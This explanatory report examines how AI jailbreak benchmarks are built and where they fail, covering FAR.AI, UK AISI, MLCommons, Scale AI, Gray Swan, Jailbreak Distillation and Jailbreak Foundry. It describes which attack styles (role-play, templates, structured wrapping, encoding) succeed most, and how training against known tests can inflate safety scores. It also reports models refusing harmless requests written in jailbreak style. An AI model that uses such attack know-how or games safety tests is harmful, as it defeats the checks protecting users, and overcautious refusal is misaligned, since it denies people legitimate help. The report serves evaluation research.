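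FAR.AI's test excluded every attack that uses the target's replies to improve itself, because running such searches on thousands of combinations would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, models that resisted nearly every first attempt failed more often once the attacker could learn.

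OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol strengthen this doubt. Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks in OpenAI's fixed set, which automated attackers had aimed at earlier GPT models. These attacks were probably much stronger than combinations of public techniques. If OpenAI ran this test without the product's outer filters, as it did with its multi-turn test, those filters could explain why FAR.AI found nothing. Sol's zero would then be a result for the whole product, and the model without the filters would be easy to jailbreak.

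FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, but F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) first listed the model with a score of 65.35, while GPT-5.4 had scored 95.42 in May. F5 and FAR.AI used different attacks and measures, so both results may be right. Judged only by FAR.AI's count, GPT-5.5 would be level with Fable 5.

It is also plausible that developers had prepared for these attacks, because most of the techniques were public. FAR.AI expected developers to have blocked well-known prompts, so it rewrote each technique instead of copying it. This makes it unlikely that the models were just recognizing exact prompts, but a developer could still have trained on the same kinds of attack. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), co-written by the person who runs FAR.AI, says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn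 of it.

Fable 5 had been through such a repair two weeks before FAR.AI tested it. The US Commerce Department had imposed controls because of what Anthropic called a narrow, non-universal jailbreak, and these kept the model offline for 18 days in June. According to F5, Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests, but that also blocked some legitimate coding requests. Fable 5 could therefore fail in ways that a count of universal jailbreaks would leave out. There is no evidence that the reported technique was among the 67, so the episode doesn't show that the repair affected FAR.AI's result.

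Training a model against public jailbreak techniques can also make it more robust. If it then resists thousands of new combinations of those techniques, it has learned more than a list of prompts. But even if none of these attacks succeed, that is weak evidence about how well the model would resist attackers who develop their own techniques.

### Findings of the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs specialists who spend much longer on each system than leaderboard testing allows. AISI says it has jailbroken every model it has tested, and that some safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break than they used to. It has also developed an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks against the most robust deployed defenses using only the system's responses. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how his AISI team found attacks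 on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, then worked with the companies to fix the vulnerabilities.

These findings predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't prove that either model has a universal jailbreak. But the same two companies' earlier safeguards failed when experts kept trying, so it would be unwise to read a zero as immunity. The findings are also evidence that the safeguards do more than pass public tests, because AISI's own attacks have become harder to carry out. AISI is unusually well placed to observe both trends, but it also works with developers on repairs, so it helps improve the systems it later assesses.

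Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports the same pattern in a larger set of results. The 1.8 million attempts to misuse 22 anonymized models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviors, a rate of about 3.4%, yet every model was vulnerable. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders cannot compare their scores with those on public benchmarks.

Gray Swan, the company whose attacks OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, covers later models such as Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, failing in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Argon's result could mean that it is more robust than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did badly in FAR.AI's test, or that Google's models resist prompt injection better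 than jailbreaks. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks could not have detected.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Two further experiments on the same four models would show which explanation of the zeros is right. One would use new, unpublished fixed techniques. To match the difficulty of the public ones, the tester would select techniques that produce universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 about as often, in roughly 6% of random combinations. The other would use adaptive attacks, with the same budget for each model.

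| Explanation | New fixed techniques on Fable 5 and Sol | Adaptive attacks on Fable 5 and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | Few or no universal jailbreaks | Rare success, at far greater cost than on Grok |
| Test too basic | Few or no universal jailbreaks | Frequent success, at a cost closer to Grok's |
| Preparation for documented techniques | Many universal jailbreaks | Frequent success |

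Suppose 1,000 combinations of the new techniques produced 60 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 40 on Fable 5. Fable 5's earlier result of zero would then have come largely from preparation. If they instead produced 60 on Grok and none on Fable 5, the tester would need the adaptive attacks to tell whether Fable 5's safeguards were strong or the fixed techniques were too weak. For adaptive attacks, the cost of succeeding is a better measure than whether they succeed, because an attacker with a large enough budget may succeed against all four models.

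FAR.AI has left adaptive attacks to a future version of its leaderboard, and its current test will become less informative. Before publication, FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted version of its report so that they could improve their safeguards. This was responsible, but any of them can now train against the exact techniques used in the test. If the next Grok or Gemini scores zero, preparation for the test will be a much more likely explanation than it was for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

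## Attack sets that evaluators keep private

FAR.AI's test lost some of its value once developers had seen its techniques. An evaluator can avoid this by using a held-out attack set, which it hides from the models' developers. Developers can't train on prompts they haven't seen, so a low attack success rate (ASR) on that set is better evidence that a safeguard works in general.

In the simplest arrangement, an outside organization writes the prompts, runs them on each model and publishes a score. Developers learn how their models did, and perhaps which kinds of attack worked best, but not the wording of any prompt. In practice, evaluators keep some parts of a test private and publish others.

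### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, completed its first full jailbreak test in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues built it on AILuminate, the consortium's general safety test (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each language it supports, about half in a public Practice set and the rest in a private Official set.

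The harmful requests in the jailbreak test, called seeds, come from the public half. Maple and colleagues gave the Practice prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They ranked these by how many models had responded safely and kept the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories, such as hate and violent crime. Two reviewers then chose 24 from each category, for a total of 264 seeds.

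Maple and colleagues transformed the seeds with 12 jailbreak attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They left one attack out of the analysis because of a problem with the automated judge. They tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with a single message per attempt. The published material is enough to understand the method but not to repeat the test:

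| Part of the test | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The Practice set they come from | The jailbreak prompts made from them |
| Attacks | A classification of 17 mechanisms in eight categories | The attacks chosen, their code, and which attack went with which seed |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, instructions and thresholds |
| Results | Each model's grade and resilience gap; averages by hazard and by attack category | Each model's results by hazard or by attack category |

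MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice before publishing. They could decline publication only if a license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

### The resilience gap

Maple and colleagues gave each model the seeds in their original wording and again as jailbreaks. The resilience gap is the resulting drop in the share of safe responses:

resilience gap = share safe with plain requests − share safe under attack

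Over all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the gap is

(100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65) = 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 points

The gap between the rates of unsafe responses with and without an attack separates the attack's effect from failures that would have happened anyway. For requests about violent crime, the models gave unsafe responses 1.56% of the time without an attack (3 responses out of 192) and 16.67% of the time under attack. For requests for sexual content, the rate was 20.31% without an attack and 17.67% under attack. The attacks therefore greatly increased the rate for violent crime but had no effect on the rate for sexual content, or slightly reduced it.

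A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. For example, a model that gives unsafe responses to 30% of requests, with or without a jailbreak, has a gap of zero. A developer could also shrink its model's gap by making the model less careful with plain requests. Maple and colleagues avoid rewarding this by grading each model on its rate of unsafe responses relative to a reference model's rate.

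The average also hides large differences by model size and attack type. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Attacks that used role-play or templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and those that wrapped the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rate was only 12% to 15% for encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text. An attacker would soon learn to prefer the first two types, so the 18.65% average understates the danger.

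The judge's errors add more uncertainty. On a sample labeled by people, mostly one person per response, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even for a model that gave only safe responses, and the rate under attack was 18.65%. The labeled sample probably contained a smaller share of easy refusals than the full test.

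Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues note that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests, so some of the 7.57-point gap may come from extra false alarms. If the judge were otherwise accurate, a rise of 8 or 9 points in its false-alarm rate under attack would produce the whole gap. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades.

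### Models that did better under attack

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain wording. Asking these models directly for harmful help would have worked more often than using an attack picked at random.

Maple and colleagues suggest that such models may refuse the style of a jailbreak rather than its content. A developer can train a model to recognize the features of known jailbreaks and reject any prompt that has them, even if the request is harmless. In the bakery example, the assistant would refuse to give the bakery's opening hours to a customer who asked in a role-play, but might reveal the lemon cake recipe to someone who found an unfamiliar way to ask. Private prompts that share the style of public ones offer little protection against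 this overfitting.

Other explanations are possible. A model may give a harmless answer because it does not understand an encoded request, or the judge may not recognize an unsafe answer in an unusual format. The model may also be robust. Chance could produce a small negative gap, since each model answered only 264 plain requests, which gives a rate of 11% a margin of error of about 4 points. The choice of seeds may also have contributed. Each seed had already drawn unsafe responses from at least two models in its plain wording, and a jailbreak that changes the wording may remove whatever caused them.

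MLCommons's results don't distinguish between these explanations, but a tester could check the first by putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests in plain wording. If it refuses 70% of them inside a jailbreak, it is reacting mainly to style, whereas at 5% it is probably responding to the content of the request.

Maple and colleagues may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. They also argue that society may lose little if models refuse jailbreak-style prompts. That is plausible for encoded text, which few ordinary users send, but less so for role-play, which is popular with novelists and game players.

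### Scale AI's and Gray Swan's tests

Ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts for *Adversarial Robustness*, the first of two jailbreak leaderboards that Scale AI has run. They followed jailbreaks circulating online and developed their own, most of which were available nowhere else. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025.

Scale AI took several steps to avoid favoring any model. The red-teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without a target model, and a colleague who had seen no model's responses decided which prompts to keep. The red-teamers warmed up on three commercial products that Scale AI thought unlikely to be derived from a ranked model, and Scale AI excluded the 212 warm-up prompts. However, the red-teamers had trained mostly on Llama 2 13B Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI acknowledged that this could bias the results for or against these models, because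 they may have learned from past attacks, but the red-teamers may also have learned their weaknesses.

Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a newer test, FORTRESS, with about 1,010 expert-written prompts on weapons, political violence and crime. Scale AI published 500 of them and keeps the rest private to prevent contamination. Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response gives usable help. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The risk score is the average share of questions answered "yes".

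FORTRESS also pairs each attack with a harmless request on a similar topic, so a model can't do well on both scores just by refusing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the lowest risk scores, 12.96, but refused 21% of the harmless requests. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning had a higher risk score, 24.76, and refused only 2%. This check can catch a model that refuses whole topics, but it may miss one that refuses anything written like a jailbreak, unless the harmless requests are written that way too.

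Gray Swan keeps all its benchmark items private. By December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Its tests covered 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of single attempts at chemical misuse and 2.9% at biological misuse. Those on Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed in 5.7% and 6.2%, respectively. Readers may reuse the published charts and data but can't check them against the prompts.

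According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also does business with the companies it ranks. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, in a regional edition of Forbes, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as clients. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

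Gray Swan developed 12 safety benchmarks with Nvidia, yet it ranked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the model most vulnerable to prompt injection, with an attack success rate of 94.3% within 15 attacks. That ranking is evidence against the suspicion that Gray Swan favors its partners. But Gray Swan also appears to be evaluating its own product, because the tracker includes results for a version of that model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently one that Gray Swan had hardened with its own technology.

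These four tests differ more in their ties to developers than in their secrecy:

| Test | What is private | Steps against bias | Ties to the companies tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 | Attacks, finished prompts, judge's settings | Excludes models used to write attacks or judge responses, with one exception | One of the researchers works at Google DeepMind, and Google made two of the eight models |
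| Adversarial Robustness | Most of the red-teamers' own techniques | Most prompts had no target model; a separate person selected them | Red-teamers had trained on models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| FORTRESS | About half of the prompts | Red-teamers developed prompts against a balanced mix of models; three judges vote | The judges come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the leaderboard ranks them too |
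| Frontier Hazard Tracker | All benchmark items | Gray Swan says it funds the tests and controls the findings | Sells testing and security products to several of the developers |

Scale AI's rules for FORTRESS cover prompts and scoring but not funding or conflicts of interest. Maple and colleagues set no funding rule either. Scale AI also contributes to Nvidia's Model Risk Bench, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. This public suite combines tests with training to fix the weaknesses they reveal, so developers may end up training for the tests that measure their progress.

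### BenchRisk's longevity score

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well a benchmark's design protects it. Their system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who rely on it and 196 measures that reduce these risks. They scored 26 benchmarks on five dimensions, including longevity, which covers damage that builds up over time, for example when developers train on the test prompts.

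BenchRisk calculates each risk as severity × likelihood, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Likelihood starts at 1, the worst case. One longevity risk is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, and it has a severity of 0.8:

0.8 × 1 = 0.8

McGregor and colleagues estimate that restricting runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, which leaves

0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24

The benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points, which BenchRisk rounds to 0.6. AILuminate earned these points because it restricts runs, while WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, earned none. The longevity score adds up the points from every longevity risk, so higher is better. If two measures each halve a likelihood, BenchRisk calculates that a quarter of it remains, which assumes the second works equally well when the first is already in place.

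These inputs are all expert estimates. Nobody measured how often unlimited runs spoil a benchmark or how much a restriction helps. If the restriction cut the likelihood by 40% instead of 70%, the remaining risk would double to 0.48. The experts can also disagree about what a benchmark does. When five of the researchers separately judged which of 196 measures one benchmark had adopted, they all agreed on 117.

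Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk's finding that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. This is partly due to the scoring rules, which award points for restrictions that open benchmarks don't have. Several people worked on both papers, and AILuminate does well in the worked example. BenchRisk is therefore more useful as a checklist of weaknesses than as a measurement of how long a benchmark will last.

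### How private prompts reach developers

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send every prompt to the developer's servers. The developer may log the prompts, and its misuse detection systems are likely to flag them. OpenAI, for example, used jailbreaks from ChatGPT traffic in one of its o1 tests. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the prompts, but the evaluator can't easily check whether it complies.

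Maple and colleagues left closed models out of their first full test partly because of this risk and partly because the terms of hosted services may prohibit adversarial testing. They ran open-weight models through a hosting company, Together AI, which let them control who kept the data. But their benchmark therefore omits ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the products for which the public most needs an outside test. Gray Swan does test closed models, but this requires sending them its prompts.

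Scores can also leak information, even if the prompts stay secret. A developer that can get scores for many versions of a model can release the one with the best result, as with Meta's variants on Chatbot Arena. That result will partly reflect luck. If the developer also learns which hazards or attacks caused the failures, it can target them in training.

Gray Swan (2026) announced in May that its benchmarks were part of leading developers' safety testing before release. If those benchmarks share prompts with the public tracker, the developers could compare versions in this way, though there is no evidence that any of them did.

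In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers paying clients reproducible transcripts and raw data from the attempts, as well as scores. These may help developers fix a model, but they also reveal how Gray Swan's attackers work.

Much of Gray Swan's attack material comes from Arena, its platform for public red-teaming competitions. Forbes reports that Gray Swan uses Arena data to train an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal. A company that buys the filter may therefore get protection against attacks from the same source as the tracker's, without seeing a test item. Developers have also worked on the competitions. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a report on a large public prompt-injection contest.

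A developer can also prepare for a private test whose techniques are public. MLCommons took its attacks from existing work and its seeds from a public set of about 12,000 prompts. A developer could combine those prompts with published techniques from each of the eight categories and train on the results. A low ASR on the MLCommons test would then be weak evidence that the model resists new techniques. MLCommons plans to take future seeds from its private Official set, which will hide the seeds but not the techniques.

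How much a leak distorts the results depends on what the developer learns. If a model fails on 20% of a private set and its developer obtains a random tenth of the prompts and fixes the model's failures on them, the attack success rate falls only to 18%. If the developer learns a feature that most of the prompts share, such as a style of role-play, the rate could fall much further.

### Open prompts, private prompts and audits

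The best argument for open sets is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. Because they could read the prompts, Golchin and Wetter found the near-duplicates in AdvBench, and Chouldechova and colleagues found permitted requests in a set of supposedly forbidden ones.

In MLCommons's test, Maple and colleagues broke their own rules by testing a Qwen model that had helped write the prompts for one of the secret attacks. They noticed only after the test, disclosed the mistake, and calculated that it could not have changed the model's grade. No outsider could have found this mistake, so readers have to trust that there were no others like it.

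The tested developer may be the only outside party able to find errors in a private set. According to *gray swan*, a web page about the company, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in a prompt-injection benchmark used to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The corrections may well have been right, but a developer has more reason to look for errors that lower its score than for errors that raise it, and competitors without access to the set can't look for the errors it misses.

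Open sets also let more people take part, including students and small developers who have no relationship with an evaluator. Gray Swan gets some of this wider participation by holding competitions. In its November 2026 challenge, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. But Gray Swan's own researchers write and run the benchmarks, so letting many people look for attacks doesn't let the public check the scores.

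Keeping an attack set private protects against misuse as well as overfitting. A published jailbreak can work for years on copies of an open-weight model, because nobody can update them all. Maple and colleagues therefore treated each release of information as irreversible and considered the worst harm it could realistically cause.

The benchmark's developers also withhold each model's results on individual hazards, partly because they can't yet attach reliable margins of error. For now, a school choosing a model can't use the benchmark to tell which one is weakest on self-harm. For weapons of mass harm, the developers expect never to publish more than averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, they intend to publish each model's results later, because experts told them this would help organizations that respond to such abuse.

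McGregor and colleagues want some benchmarks to stay public because researchers make faster progress with a benchmark they can download, but they think people who have to decide whether a model is safe need one that developers haven't trained on. This seems right for jailbreaks. A researcher comparing two attacks loses little by using public prompts, provided the tested models weren't trained on them. But a developer that cites a low attack success rate as evidence of safety should get it from a set it hasn't seen.

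Audited access is a compromise in which the evaluator keeps the prompts secret but lets approved outsiders inspect them in confidence. An auditor could rerun part of the test, relabel a sample of responses, and check whether the evaluator had dropped any unfavorable results. This would provide most of the benefits of reproduction and some of the benefits of open error-finding without giving developers anything to train on, but it would do little to widen participation.

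An audit is convincing only if the auditor is independent. MLCommons reserves its full records for authorized auditors and trusted researchers, but it has reported only one review, in which a member organization examined the attack code. A member has an interest in the benchmark's reputation, and MLCommons decides whom to authorize.

Existing rules on independence may not be strict enough to solve this. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for outside evaluations don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, and can't prevent evaluators from softening their findings for fear of losing access to future models. Bak-Coleman illustrates these weaknesses with an invented company, not a real case of misconduct. Auditors who depend on an evaluator for their next invitation could face the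 same pressure to soften their findings.

A partly open set would let the public do some of the checking. Anyone can look for errors in FORTRESS's 500 public prompts. If Scale AI also published separate scores for the public and private prompts, readers could see whether a model did much better on the public ones, which its developer could have trained on. This comparison would come close to the matched test described earlier if Scale AI had chosen at random which prompts to publish. For a model in the middle of the ranking, the published margins of error suggest that a difference of less than about 5 points between the two scores could be due to chance.

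## Attack sets that are regenerated or updated

Evaluators can also limit overfitting by replacing their prompts before developers have had much time to fit models to them. This helps with both public prompts and private ones that may have leaked. How much evaluators can learn from a new version depends on what they change.

### Three kinds of renewal

Suppose the bakery assistant has learned to refuse a well-known role-play that asks for the lemon cake recipe. A tester can write another role-play with the same aim, switch to a different attack method, or ask for a different secret, such as what the bakery pays for flour. Each change can expose a different kind of overfitting:

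| What the evaluator renews | Bakery example | Overfitting it can detect | Overfitting it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, using known attack methods | A new role-play about the cake | Memorized prompts | Training on the same methods or requests |
| Attack methods | A translated request for the cake recipe | Training on known methods | Training on the same requests |
| Harmful requests | A role-play about flour prices | Training on the listed requests | Training on known methods |

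In each case, a higher attack success rate (ASR) on the new version may just mean that the new material is harder.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) similarly distinguishes new forms of jailbreak from new kinds of harm. It describes a safety filter that monitors live traffic for both and is updated when either appears. A filter can need both kinds of update, because one that detects every published jailbreak may still have no category for a harm its designers didn't list.

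### How Jailbreak Distillation builds a benchmark

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automate the first kind of renewal and make the second easier. Their program builds a benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. It runs existing attack methods against four small open models, called development models, to turn the requests into a large pool of candidate prompts.
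3. It counts how many of the development models each candidate jailbreaks.
4. It selects 500 prompts, which the tester then runs on other models.

Every model gets the same 500 prompts, so the results are easier to compare than when attackers adapt during a test. The compute-heavy search also happens only once. The evaluator can renew the benchmark by rerunning the program with different random choices, or by adding new development models and attack methods.

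The researchers, from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, judge a benchmark by three qualities. Effectiveness is its average ASR over all the tested models. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They measure diversity in two ways: coverage is the share of the 200 requests that appear in the benchmark, and versatility is the share on which at least one prompt succeeds, averaged over the models. These are the results for single-turn prompts on ten models that played no part in the selection:

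| Benchmark | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests without an attack | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| WildJailbreaks, an existing set of jailbreaks | 63.2% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Random selection from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that beat the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

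Choosing the prompts that succeeded against the most development models raised effectiveness by almost 29 points over random selection. But it left out 45 of the 200 requests and separated only 32 of the 45 model pairs, compared with 39 for random selection. A benchmark is bad at telling models apart when nearly all of them fail it, just as when nearly all of them pass. Choosing the best prompts for each request looks like the better method for comparing models, since it separated 38 pairs and covered every request.

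The high success rates on new models contrast with the replay experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which saved attacks rarely worked on models they had not originally succeeded against. One likely reason is that Jailbreak Distillation keeps prompts that have already worked on several models. The two studies also tested different models, so this selection may not explain the whole difference.

### Whether renewal exposed any overfitting

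Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues present easy renewal as a remedy for contamination, the leaking of test prompts into training data. They regenerated their benchmark without reusing any of the original 500 prompts and ranked ten models on both versions. The two rankings were similar, with 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.822).

However, this experiment tests stability, not resistance to overfitting. None of the models is known to have trained on the first version, so there may have been no overfitting to detect. The published results therefore show only that renewal is easy. A direct test would train a copy of one model on the first 500 prompts and run it on both versions. If its ASR fell from 80% to 5% on the old prompts but only to 75% on the new ones, renewal would have exposed memorization. If it fell to 5% on both, the model would have learned to resist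 more than the exact prompts, and the evaluator would need new attack methods to find out how much more.

One result suggests that even fresh prompts can give a misleading score. A version of Llama 3 8B labeled "RR" had an ASR of 7.0%. It appears to use the circuit-breaker defense, which failed far more often against human and adaptive attackers. The score is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that every model they evaluated had an ASR above 60%.

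Jailbreak Distillation could also penalize relatives of its development models, much as OpenAI's fixed set may have penalized older GPT models. But when the researchers removed the Llama models from development, the ASR of the larger Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%.

### Jailbreak Foundry and the delay in adding attacks

To renew attack methods, an evaluator has to turn each new research paper into a working program. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbreak Foundry* that engineers usually do this by hand, so benchmarks add attacks weeks or months after publication. In their ICML 2026 presentation, they cite catalogs of more than 200 attacks and describe a coverage gap that starts growing as soon as a benchmark freezes its list.

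Jailbreak Foundry gives this work to three language models. One reads the paper, along with its code if available, and writes a specification. Another writes the program, and a third checks it line by line against the specification and requests corrections. The process takes 28 minutes on average. Fang and colleagues then repeat a test from the original paper, matching its requests, target model and judge as closely as they can, and calculate

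deviation = reproduced ASR − reported ASR

Across 30 attacks, the reproductions typically deviated by just under 6 points in either direction, and individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The mean deviation was only +0.26 points because positive and negative deviations cancelled out.

The procedure also favors high results. If a reproduction falls more than 10 points short, another AI agent tries to repair it, but an equally large overshoot triggers no repair. The researchers report that this step raised the average of six attacks by 8.6 points, which adds about 1.7 points to the mean over all 30. An unusually strong reproduction may still be a good test of a model, but it differs somewhat from the attack in the original paper.

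Reproductions of five attacks averaged an ASR of 66.5% when built from the paper alone and 86.3% when built with the original code, while the papers had reported 77.0%. Fang and colleagues checked four of the attacks by hand and found that all four followed the described method. These checks are fairly good evidence that the programs work as intended, but matching a published ASR doesn't show that the published figure was right, because a faithful reproduction repeats the error if the original judge was too lenient.

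The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with AdvBench requests and a single judge. GPT-5.1's average ASR was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B averaged 9.1%. Half of the attacks failed on every request to that model, but one succeeded on 82%. The model could have looked almost immune on a benchmark that stopped adding attacks before including that one.

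Age alone doesn't explain which attacks worked on GPT-5.1. If the model had overfitted to published methods, older attacks should mostly fail and newer ones succeed. Two attacks from October 2025 did succeed on at least 90% of requests, and two from 2023 failed every time. But an attack from October 2024 succeeded on 78% of requests, and one from June 2025 never worked.

Jailbreak Foundry updates the attack methods but not the requests, so a model could still score well because it has learned to recognize AdvBench's requests. Jailbreak Distillation has the same limitation with HarmBench.

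### Comparing scores after a benchmark changes

SORRY-Bench tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, and changing those requests can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, began with 450 requests in 45 categories. They later removed a category on impersonation, leaving 440 requests. *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) explains that the category's definition was ambiguous and that most models complied with its requests to some extent.

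The share of requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled fell from 18% to 16%, and GPT-4o's fell from 31% to 30%, although Xie and colleagues used the same dated releases of both models. Removing the ten requests on impersonation could alone explain GPT-3.5's decline. If it had fulfilled 81 of the original 450 requests, including all ten of these, it would have fulfilled 71 of the remaining 440, or 16%. Xie and colleagues also retrained their judge on a slightly smaller set of labels, which may have had a small effect.

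This revision was reasonable, and it changed scores by only a point or two. But a developer comparing its old and new scores could mistake the change for progress. Both versions also remain in circulation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page still describes the 450-request version and marks it as saturated.

Other benchmarks may change much more between versions. *MobileJailBench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate phones. Its attacks get stronger within a release, and new releases add tasks that target weaknesses found in earlier tests. A higher ASR on the next release could therefore reflect a harder test even if the agents have improved.

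### Using a reference model to link versions

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. Statisticians can link an old basket to a new one by pricing both in the same period. An evaluator can similarly link two versions of a benchmark by running both on an unchanged reference model.

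Suppose a model's ASR is 5% on version 1 and 12% on version 2, and the evaluator also tests an older open-weight model as a reference:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| Unchanged reference model | 6% | 10% | 4 points |

The reference model's safeguards can't have weakened, so its 4-point rise is an estimate of how much harder version 2 is. Subtracting it leaves

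7 − 4 = 3 points

More than half of the rise therefore comes from the harder test. If we compare odds instead, as in the earlier example of a matched test, the harder test accounts for about 3.4 points of the rise, leaving 3.6.

If the evaluator ran both versions on the same copy of the model, the remaining 3 points could be a sign of overfitting to version 1. If the developer updated the model between the two tests, the update may also have weakened the safeguards. The 3 points could also be due to chance. With 500 prompts in each version and independent results, their margin of error would be almost 5 points, so the evaluator could not rule out that the whole rise came from the change of test.

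The method also assumes that the new version is harder for both models by about the same amount. But in Jailbreak Foundry's results, attacks that wrap a request in a structured format succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. If version 2 contained more of these attacks, it would look no harder than version 1 when measured on GPT-OSS-120B, and the rise in GPT-5.1's ASR would look like overfitting. Using several different reference models would make this mistake less likely. None of them should have been used to select the prompts, since choosing prompts that succeed against a reference model would automatically raise its ASR.

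An evaluator can instead keep some of the same prompts in every version. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains how these "anchor items" put different versions on a common scale, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes linking versions through shared test-takers, the role a reference model plays. If a developer trains on the anchor prompts, the new version will look harder than it is, so the anchors need to stay secret, like the prompts that Maple and colleagues withhold.

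With enough data, an evaluator can estimate the difficulty of each prompt separately. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits such statistical models to 5,255 test items and 192 AI models, and finds that a fixed set of 25 items can recover a model's general tendency to comply with harmful requests. A set that small would be easy to repeat in every version of a benchmark, but also to train on if it leaked.

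OpenAI could have used either form of linking when it replaced its jailbreak tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining stable anchors with new hidden items, dated releases and regular human checks. It also warns against assuming a test is valid just because it changes.

### Training on the generator

Replacing the prompts offers little protection if a developer can train on the process that produces them. Jailbreak Distillation uses public requests and attack methods with public code, so a developer could repeat the process 100 times and train its model on the resulting 50,000 prompts. The model might then have an ASR of 3% on three versions of the benchmark that share no prompts, but 40% on attacks that use an unfamiliar method. The steady scores across versions would look like evidence against overfitting.

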